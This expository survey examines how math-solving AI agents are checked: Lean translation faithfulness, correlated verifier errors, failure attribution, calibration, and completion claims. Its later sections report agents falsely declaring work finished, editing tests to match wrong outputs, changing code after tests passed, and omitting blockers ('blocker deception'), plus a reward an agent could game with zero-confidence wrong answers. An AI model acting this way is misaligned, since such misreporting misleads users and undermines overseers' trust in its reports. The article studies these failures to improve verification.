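People who can't read Lean can do part of this checking if the system translates the formal statement back into English. Students who used LeanSide agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps and 87% of the faithful ones. In 11 rounds of revision, a student discovered a mistake by seeing an unwanted correction, because the verified statement differed from what the student had written. In three cases, however, students overlooked an unfaithful translation, usually because the step had a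 green mark and they were looking at the steps with error messages, and their revisions made no progress.

The translation back into English doesn't reveal everything. One student read the comments in the Lean code and found that a verified step was true only because both sides reduced to 0, which was not the reason the student had in mind.

Judging a Lean translation requires knowing the mathematics as well as the language, and experts make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a ProofNet exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space. It asks for a subspace U that shares only 0 with the null space of T and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version doesn't require the space to be finite-dimensional, and they write that the theorem needs this condition. But the theorem holds without it, because the axiom of choice, which is available in Lean, implies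 that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space can serve as U. The Lean version is therefore a more general theorem that is still true.

### Two theorems about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A famous question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, which also has a computer-checkable version. Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

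Both proofs are correct, but they prove different theorems. Let B(f) mean that some smooth initial flow blows up under the force f. In September, OpenAI proved that B(f) holds for some smooth f, and in November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved B(0). Zero is a smooth force, so if the other conditions are the same, the November theorem implies the September one. The converse does not follow, because the September flow might not blow up without the force. The official description of the Millennium Prize problem allows a smooth force in a proof of blow-up, so the September theorem resolves the prize question, but it does not settle whether a fluid can blow up with no force applied.

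Suppose a Lean statement of Navier–Stokes blowup left out the requirement that the force stay smooth at all times. A prover could then take a fluid in a box with periodic boundaries and push all of it in one direction with the force 1/(1 − t)², where t is time. If the fluid starts with speed 1, its speed is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The speed is the same everywhere, so viscosity and pressure have no effect, and the proof needs only basic calculus. The kernel would accept the proof even if the theorem were named `navier_stokes_blowup`, because Lean does not check whether a theorem's name matches its statement.

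## How an early error reaches the final answer, and why it is hard to trace

A Lean kernel can check every step of a proof and still miss an error the agent made earlier, when it translated the problem. Other checks can miss this kind of error too.

### One hundred invented problems

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An agent receives 100 problems and misreads 10 of them. It writes faulty code for 9 of the other 90, which leaves 81 right answers. In general, the share of right answers is

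P(reads correctly) × P(codes correctly, given a correct reading),

here 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each further link adds a factor, so an agent with five links that each work 95% of the time gets only 77% of the problems right. (The product ignores repairs and lucky cases, such as a wrong constraint that leaves the optimum unchanged.)

We can now add a check that passes 98% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. One version interprets the problem independently. The other uses the agent's interpretation, so it can't detect a misreading and passes the resulting answer 98% of the time.

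| | Answers | Passed, fresh reading | Passed, inherited reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 81 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Misread | 10 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| Miscoded | 9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| All | 100 | 87.0 | 92.8 |
| Wrong share of those passed | | 8.7% | 14.4% |

With the inherited misreading, acceptances rise from 87 to 93 even though the agent performs worse. A user who watched only the pass rate would mistake the increase for progress.

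Let a be the share of right answers, t the share of right answers that pass and f the share of wrong answers that pass. Then

P(right, given a pass) = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f).

The share of wrong answers that the check passes, f, is an average over different kinds of error. If a share wᵢ of the wrong answers has cause i, and the check passes a share fᵢ of those, then f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … . In the example, f is 40% when the check reads the problem afresh and 70.5% when it inherits the solver's reading. Assuming that the check errs independently of the solver means using the same fᵢ for every cause. This hides the quantity that matters here, the chance that the check passes an answer when the solver has misread the problem.

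Adding more checks that inherit the misreading hardly helps. Two of them leave the wrong share at 12.4%, and no number of them can bring it below 11%, because misread and right answers pass at the same rate and so stay in the ratio 10 to 81. Two checks that each read the problem afresh and err independently would cut the wrong share to 3.8%. Replacing the single inheriting check with one that rereads the problem but catches fewer coding errors would help more than adding a second one like it. If the replacement passed 60% of miscoded answers and 40% of misread ones, the wrong share would be 10.6%.

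### What is known about the hidden quantity

Published pass rates are nearly always averages. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on 500 MATH problems. At those rates, 8.6% of the invented agent's accepted answers would be wrong, but only if its errors were as easy to catch as the ones in that test. Another model in their review passed 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers it was tested on were artificially corrupted, though, and may have been easier to spot than a solver's own mistakes.

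*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) sorts wrongly accepted proofs by type of error. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs, 11 of which were based on a misinterpretation of the problem. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller model, accepted 251, including 33 with this error. The breakdown omits how many such proofs each model caught, so we can't calculate the share that each accepted.

The effect of repeating an error is clearer in simple arithmetic. *The Validation Gap* (2025) gave small models solutions in which the same wrong number appeared in both the working and the final answer. The best model detected such errors with an average accuracy of only 41%. These models had at most a few billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

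The broadest evidence comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), in which Lu, Teehan and colleagues had 37 open models solve problems and judge one another's solutions on nine test sets, including GSM8K's school problems and AIME's competition problems. They define a check's "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. For the invented agent, the gain is 91.3 − 81 = 10.3 points when the checker reads the problem afresh, but 4.6 points when it inherits the earlier reading, so the shared misreading removes more than half of the gain.

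In tests, the gain from checking was smallest when a model judged its own solutions, larger when it judged those of another model in the same family, and largest when it judged those of a model from a different family. The more a solver's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Training for reasoning made the Qwen models better solvers, but it also made them accept more of their own mistakes. Mathematical problems were among those where checking helped most.

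Shared errors may not explain all of this. Qwen3 already used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions, so the remaining errors were ones its own checking had missed, and a second check by the same model could catch few of them. Either way, it is better to use a different model as the judge.

Lu and colleagues also treat the gain as a limit on how much an agent can achieve by retrying a problem until the check accepts an answer. With ten attempts per problem, the measured improvements were close to the predicted ones. That average can still hide problems the model misreads every time, and retrying those only produces more answers to the wrong question.

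### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model is a useful check only if it tends to be right where the first is wrong. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models answered 500 everyday calculation questions. Even the answer pattern of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most distinctive of the five, correlated at about 0.38 to 0.54 with those of most of the others. Some of that correlation must come from differences in question difficulty, because every model tends to fail on hard questions.

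*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) looked at the size and direction of errors. Fifteen small models made Fermi estimates, rough calculations of unknown quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. For N estimates with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent estimates is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

Thirty estimates with a correlation of ρ = 0.591 provide only as much information as 1.65 independent ones, and even infinitely many would provide only as much as 1.69. Averaging all 15 models did not reduce their bias at all, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. Errors in the answer key could also make models appear to share errors, but removing the suspicious items changed little.

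The nine leading judges mentioned earlier with the SageMath study were together worth about two votes. The same formula gives them a correlation of about 0.44. Estimation is a different task from judging a solution, so the two numbers may be similar by coincidence.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. They tested 38 models, or 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks that included GSM8K and AIME. The average agreement was about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Pairs whose writing had the most similar sequential patterns scored 0.167, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. How similar the models' writing was in meaning made almost no difference.

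The 0.14 figure combines failing on the same questions with choosing the same wrong answer. It is an average over all ten benchmarks, with no separate figure for mathematics. Choosing models that write differently may reduce shared errors, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether doing so improves a panel of judges. Their models also worked without tools. A code interpreter might remove many shared arithmetic errors but leave the shared misreadings.

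Picking a model from another company probably helps somewhat, but it is no guarantee. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among 349 models, pairs from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, other things being equal. A shared architecture added 7.6 points. The Fermi study, however, found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

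More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong. This weakens the case for pairing the two best models available, though the result comes from general multiple-choice tests, and strong models may agree more because only the most misleading questions are left for them to fail. Two models are much less likely to agree by accident on a wrong number than on a wrong multiple-choice option. If they give the same wrong number, they have probably made the same mistake, as when gpt-3.5-turbo got 24 for the letters of NINE in both prose and Python.

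### Tracing failures in general agents

If an accepted answer turns out to be wrong, someone has to find where the run went wrong. The main studies of this task use agents that search the web, repair software or act out office workflows, not agents that solve mathematics. The percentages below therefore show what makes tracing difficult, but they can't be read as rates for maths agents.

Many of them use Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that had to count the films common to two rankings. At step 12 the agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16 it left *Demon Slayer*, tenth in the domestic ranking, out of the comparison and used the eleventh film instead. At step 19 it counted the resulting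 list correctly, but reported five shared films instead of six because the list was wrong. In the book bag example, SymPy likewise gave a correct solution to the wrong equation.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked recent models to find the decisive step in such runs:

| Model | Short runs (about 9 steps) | Long runs (about 29 steps) |
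|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long runs, which are too small to rank the models reliably. But every model did worse on the long runs than on the short ones.

How a model is asked to find the decisive error greatly affects how often it succeeds. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the wrong final answer, traces the information it used back to its sources, and then asks which correction would have prevented the failure. With the much older GPT-4o, this method found 50.0% of the decisive steps in short runs and 32.8% in long ones. When a model was given the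 whole record and asked for the step, it found 15.9% and 5.2%.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures from three systems. Planners, which divide up the task and assign the parts, caused 18% to 29% of the failures, depending on the system. In one system, Magentic-One, the tracing method found 8% of the faulty steps in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until a later step fails, while a late error often contradicts something nearby.

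The other two systems showed no such trend. Most of Magentic-One's errors came early, so the 52% must be based on few cases, but the method still did worst where most of the errors were.

The share of failures attributed to planners depends on the convention for assigning blame. TraceElephant blames a later component if it was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. If a maths agent misread a problem and then approved its own answer, TraceElephant would count this as a verification failure, while Who&When would count the misreading as the decisive step.

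The method found 30% of the faulty steps when given each component's full inputs and outputs, compared with 17% when given only the outputs. This is a reason to keep a maths agent's prompt, code and intermediate results along with its final solution.

In *AGENTTRACE*, Wang (2026) planted one bug in each of 550 synthetic runs and asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 for the original cause. It was wrong in 173 cases, and in 82 of these (47.4%) it named the step where the error surfaced. In one run, a coder wrote `=` instead of `==` at step 3, a reviewer approved the code, and the program crashed at step 5, which GPT-4 named as the original cause.

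GPT-4 had an advantage in this test because the prompt included the step at which the run had failed. A silent failure does not reveal this step, and *MAESTRO* (2026) found that wrong runs of multi-agent systems often finish without any clear error signal. Wang's own program, which ranks the steps that led to the error, was right in 94.9% of cases, and in 87.3% using position information alone. Wang had placed 90% of the bugs in steps 2 to 6, so the result may not hold for runs where the bugs are distributed differently.

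Planted errors generally seem easier to find. When Deng and colleagues gave the model GLM-5.2 a whole run and asked for the decisive step, it found the step in 17.9% of cases on *Who&When* and 69.7% on a sample from *Who&When Pro*. The latter is a collection of 12,326 failures made by inserting an error into a successful run. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the collection includes only insertions that changed the result from right to wrong. *Who&When Pro* also sometimes accepts more than one answer, which explains part of the gap.

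Benchmarks that accept only one cause per failure may also make the models look worse than they are. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible causes, and attributes much of the models' poor record to this restriction. Even TraceElephant's expert annotators often disagreed about which step was at fault. Their agreement in the first round was only 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

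### What happens when a maths run starts again

Some of these collections include mathematical runs. *Who&When Pro* relies on planted errors and includes MathChat, in which a language model solves problems in conversation with a program that runs its code. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) also planted errors, producing failures on GSM8K by instructing an agent to make a mistake at a random step.

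In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) studied errors that arose naturally. Their 1,828 runs include 429 by MathChat on olympiad problems and on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school problems. They looked for local errors that did not alone decide the outcome. Across all systems, 54.3% of the successful runs contained at least one, so finding a mistake in a failed run does not prove that it caused the failure. In one successful run, the assistant's algebra led to an impossible equation. The assistant never went back to the faulty step, but switched to searching with a program and got the right answer.

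To test how much such errors matter, Huang and colleagues restarted 50 failed and 50 successful runs of each kind from the point of the error. They did this once with the error left in and once with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| | Olympiad problems | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that now succeeded, error left in | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| Failed runs that now succeeded, error corrected | 51.0% | 49.4% |
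| Successful runs that succeeded again, error left in | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Successful runs that succeeded again, error corrected | 78.0% | 90.5% |

On the olympiad problems, correcting the error increased the share of failed runs that were rescued by 23 percentage points (95% interval: 8 to 38). On GSM-Plus, the difference was 7 points and could be due to chance. The olympiad gain may overstate how much the errors mattered, because Gemini could have supplied part of the solution along with the correction.

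In the rows without a correction, more than a quarter of the failed olympiad runs and two fifths of the failed GSM-Plus runs succeeded when the agent tried again from the same point. A developer who corrects a suspicious step, reruns the agent once and gets the right answer therefore has only weak evidence that the step caused the failure. To find out, the developer would have to repeat the run several times with the correction and several times without it.

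## How confident agents are when they are wrong

Nobody traces an error until someone suspects the answer is wrong. The user usually sees a stated confidence, a claim that the work is finished, or a remark that the tests passed.

### Calibration and confidence in wrong answers

A well-calibrated agent is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. To measure how far an agent departs from this, researchers usually sort its answers into groups with similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

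ECE = (n₁ × |a₁ − c₁| + n₂ × |a₂ − c₂| + …) / N.

N is the total number of answers, and group i contains nᵢ answers with accuracy aᵢ and average confidence cᵢ. An agent that states 95% confidence in every answer and gets 60% of them right has an error of 0.35.

Another measure, the mean confidence on incorrect predictions, uses only the wrong answers. If the agent gives m wrong answers with confidences p₁ to pₘ, it is

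MCIP = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m.

MCIP is the agent's average stated confidence when it misleads the user. It does not on its own measure calibration. An agent that states 90% confidence on each of 100 problems and gets 90 right is perfectly calibrated, but its MCIP is 0.9. A high value indicates overconfidence only if the agent is wrong much more often than its confidence implies.

### Search raises confidence and code lowers it

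Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. One answered without tools, one had instructions for using a tool, and one had also learned to use the tool through reinforcement learning. For factual questions, the tool was a search engine, with a stored copy of Wikipedia standing in for the web. For mathematics, it was a code interpreter. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the mean confidence on incorrect predictions:

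| Test set | Tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (facts) | Search | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

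Xuan and colleagues calculated confidence only on questions that all three versions of the model got wrong, so the changes in confidence do not come from a different mix of questions. With search, the model was right more often but also surer of its wrong answers. With code, its confidence in wrong answers fell, from 0.968 to 0.868 on AIME 2024.

One proposed explanation for the difference between code and search is the feedback that each gives the agent. An interpreter raises an exception when a program is faulty, whereas a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. Code may therefore give the agent a reason to doubt itself that search does not.

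After training, the agent's confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On AIME 2024, it got 18.2% of answers right and was still about 87% confident in its wrong answers. Its calibration error was 0.692, so if it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence across all answers was also about 87% (18.2% + 69.2%). When Xuan and colleagues compared right and wrong answers directly, the right answer had the higher confidence in 48.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

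On the easier MATH-500, the same calculation gives an average confidence of about 92%. Accuracy differs by 59 percentage points between the two tests, but confidence differs by only about 5. The agent seems to state high confidence whatever the problem, which is roughly accurate when the problems are easy.

The explanation from feedback also applies only to loud failures, because a program that solves the wrong equation, as in the book bag problem, raises no exception that could lower the agent's confidence. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the tool either, because the search and code agents answered different kinds of questions and were trained with different methods. A fairer test would give one agent both tools for the same questions.

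Instructions alone cut accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems from 12.2% to 4.4%, or from nearly four problems out of 30 to just over one. A model this small may be unable to write useful programs without training, so the drop is weak evidence about the large models of 2026.

### Rewarding an honest number

Xuan and colleagues also trained the model to state better-calibrated confidence. A simple reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With q = 0, right and wrong answers both earn 0 points, so a model can avoid every penalty by answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. In the search experiment, this reward cut the calibration error on NQ from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

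Their own reward keeps right and wrong answers apart:

- right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

The positive constants β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the reward. A right answer scores at least 1 point and a wrong one at most 0. With this reward, the code agent's calibration error fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. On the harder AIME problems it also fell but was still very large, going from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024 and from 0.687 to 0.519 on AIME 2025.

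Agents may also need to report more than one confidence number. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent states its confidence in the next action separately from its doubt about whether the request is complete. On household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, this improved a combined score for asking for clarification at the right moments by 73% over a single confidence number. Matsnev did not test the method on mathematics, but the distinction would be useful there because an agent can be rightly sure of a calculation and still have misread the problem.

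### Claims that a part is finished

The next three studies measure agents' claims of success rather than their confidence on competition problems. One covers finite-element analysis, which is applied mathematics. The other two cover mechanical design and system administration, which resemble mathematical work in that an agent writes code, checks it and reports the result.

In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models write programs that build mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. Each model made three attempts at each of 13 specifications, for a total of 156 attempts in each condition. Software then measured every part against its specification. They count a failure as silent only when the program produces a valid solid, the agent declares the part done, and at least one measurement is wrong.

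| Condition | Correct parts, of 156 | True completion claims | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 100 | 98 of 153 (64.1%) | 22 |
| Measurements available, but the agent may claim success for new, unmeasured code | 100 | 67.6% | 14 |
| The agent must see measurements of its final code before claiming success | 121 | 121 of 126 (96.0%) | 5 |
| A separate checker decides, using the measurements | 96 | 85 of 89 (95.5%) | 4 |

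The 64.1% figure makes single attempts look worse than they would if it counted only silent failures. Of the 55 false claims, 22 were silent, and the other 33 were for programs that produced no valid solid, which a user would notice on running them.

Agents in the second row received the same feedback from measurements as those in the third, but could change their code afterwards and declare it finished without measuring again. Requiring a measurement of the final version raised the share of true claims from 67.6% to 96.0%. Silent failures fell from 14 to 5, but this drop is less certain because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one model had more silent failures under the stricter rule.

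The separate checker was almost as reliable as the stricter rule, but it did not approve 11 correct parts, and fewer parts were correct in the first place.

Measuring first also made the stated confidence more useful. In single attempts, confidence averaged 97%, with a calibration error of 0.324. Under the stricter rule, the error fell to 0.091. Qwen3.7-Max was an exception because it stated 100% confidence whatever the outcome, even though its claims became more accurate.

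Agents sometimes claim success even after a measurement shows that they have failed. DeepSeek V3.2 had to make a bushing with a hole through its full length of 30 mm. The software reported a hole of 15 mm. The model's final reply acknowledged that this was half the required length but still declared the part done, with 60% confidence.

An ambiguous task inflates the totals. It asks for an L-shaped bracket without making clear whether the upright wall stands inside the base or is added to its edge, and Rodrigues and colleagues marked the second reading as wrong. Without this task, there were still 16 silent failures in 144 single attempts, compared with 2 in 144 under the stricter rule. Most of the errors were also far from borderline, since halving every permitted tolerance changed no verdict.

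The grader also failed silently. An early version lacked some checks, including one for how deep a hole went. When Rodrigues and colleagues tightened the grader and regraded 519 stored attempts, 18 changed from pass to fail and none the other way.

### Tests that wrong programs passed

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) gave six models 17 programming tasks in finite-element analysis, which calculates how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces and solving approximate equations for them. The agents could run their code and write their own tests before submitting. In 1,020 trials they submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) failed an independent test.

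Language models then examined how the agents had checked these 249 programs, and could assign more than one weakness to each:

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Failed programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant cases left untested | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| General properties taken as proof | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 confirmed that a matrix was symmetric and that rigid motion behaved correctly, but the results were still wrong |
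| Same error in the program and the test | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in both |
| Test, or reading of its result, adjusted to fit | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed, and the new version gave an impossible negative value |
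| Tolerance too loose | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was testing, so an answer of zero would have passed |

A wrong answer can pass checks of general properties, which are tempting because they don't require knowing the correct answer. In a counting problem, for example, an agent might confirm that its count is a positive whole number and that it grows with the size of the problem, even though the count is wrong.

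In the 30 adjusted cases, unlike the others, the test had caught the error. For example, an agent might expect 12 arrangements of the letters of NINE, get 24 from its program, and change the expected value to 24. The test now passes, but the agent has discarded its best evidence of the error. An agent can also discard such evidence without editing the test, by deciding that the result doesn't matter, much as GPT-4 dismissed a correct test of its 60° angle.

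These percentages describe only failed programs. The thirty cases in which agents adjusted their tests are 12% of the failures but 3.2% of all submissions. The true share of submissions is probably higher, because Hamdi and colleagues did not examine the successful programs. Without that comparison, it is also unclear how much each weakness contributes to failure. For example, incomplete tests are bound to be common among wrong programs that passed their tests, but they may be nearly as common among correct programs.

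The labels are uncertain too. Three language models assigned identical sets of labels to only 104 of the 249 programs, and a fourth, GPT-6 Astra, resolved the disagreements on the rest.

As a remedy, Hamdi and colleagues separated the programmer from the tester. The tester writes tests from the task description, runs them on each version of the program without seeing the source code, and alone decides when to submit. In one trial, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that matched a known exact solution to within about 10⁻¹¹. GPT-6 Astra tested it with other loads and shapes and found faults. Fable corrected one formula, further tests exposed a second mistake, and the third version passed all 27 tests and the independent evaluation.

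When GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Fable tested them, 79 of 85 were right. With the roles reversed, 75 were right. Working alone without running any code, Astra had got 70 right and Fable 74. The comparison does not show how much separating the roles helped, because neither model was tested alone with the ability to run and revise its code. Across both arrangements, the testers still approved 16 wrong programs out of 170.

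Skill at writing programs is also a poor guide to skill at testing them. When 15 models wrote programs and tests in a single response, Fable ranked first in programming, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

### What a passed check is worth

Hamdi and colleagues looked only at failures, so their study doesn't show how often a passed self-test is right. Luo, Wei and colleagues (September 2026) measured this in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* for ten agents that use typed commands to carry out tasks such as writing a script that waits for a database to start. For each run, they recreated the state in which the agent first had a complete solution, graded it, and compared the grade with the result of the agent's own check.

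The agents checked their work in 99.53% of cases. On average:

- the checks detected 61.43% of the wrong solutions;
- when a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 92.65% of cases;
- when a check found no error, the solution was right in only 51.52% of cases;
- the agents repaired 49.36% of the wrong solutions whose errors they had detected.

The agent therefore had roughly a three in ten chance of both detecting and repairing the error in a wrong first solution. Revision was still worthwhile, since the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete version and the final one.

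As with programmed checks of competition answers, the 51.52% depends heavily on how good the first solutions were. The averages imply that a little under a third of them were right. If four fifths had been right and the checks had the same error rates, about 90% of the passed solutions would have been right. An agent's statement that it checked its work can therefore be good evidence when a strong maths agent is solving easy problems, but may be weak evidence on a research problem.

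Agents can learn to check their work better. Luo and colleagues had a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters write a first solution, then had a stronger model check and repair it. Training the Qwen model on these continuations raised its success rate from 46.4% to 63.3%. The rate reached only 55.1% when the stronger model had also written the first solution. The first method probably worked better because its training data included corrections of the kinds of mistakes the Qwen model makes. Part of the gain came from better first solutions rather than better checking.

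### Obstacles that agents leave out

An agent can also mislead by omission. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two models that took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

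These tests did not concern mathematics, but the same omission is possible there. If a search for solutions times out and the agent estimates the answer from the cases it finished, the user needs to be told about the timeout, because the estimate looks the same as an answer from a completed search. The MATHSENSEI pipeline itself caused such an omission whenever it dropped the output of a crashed program.
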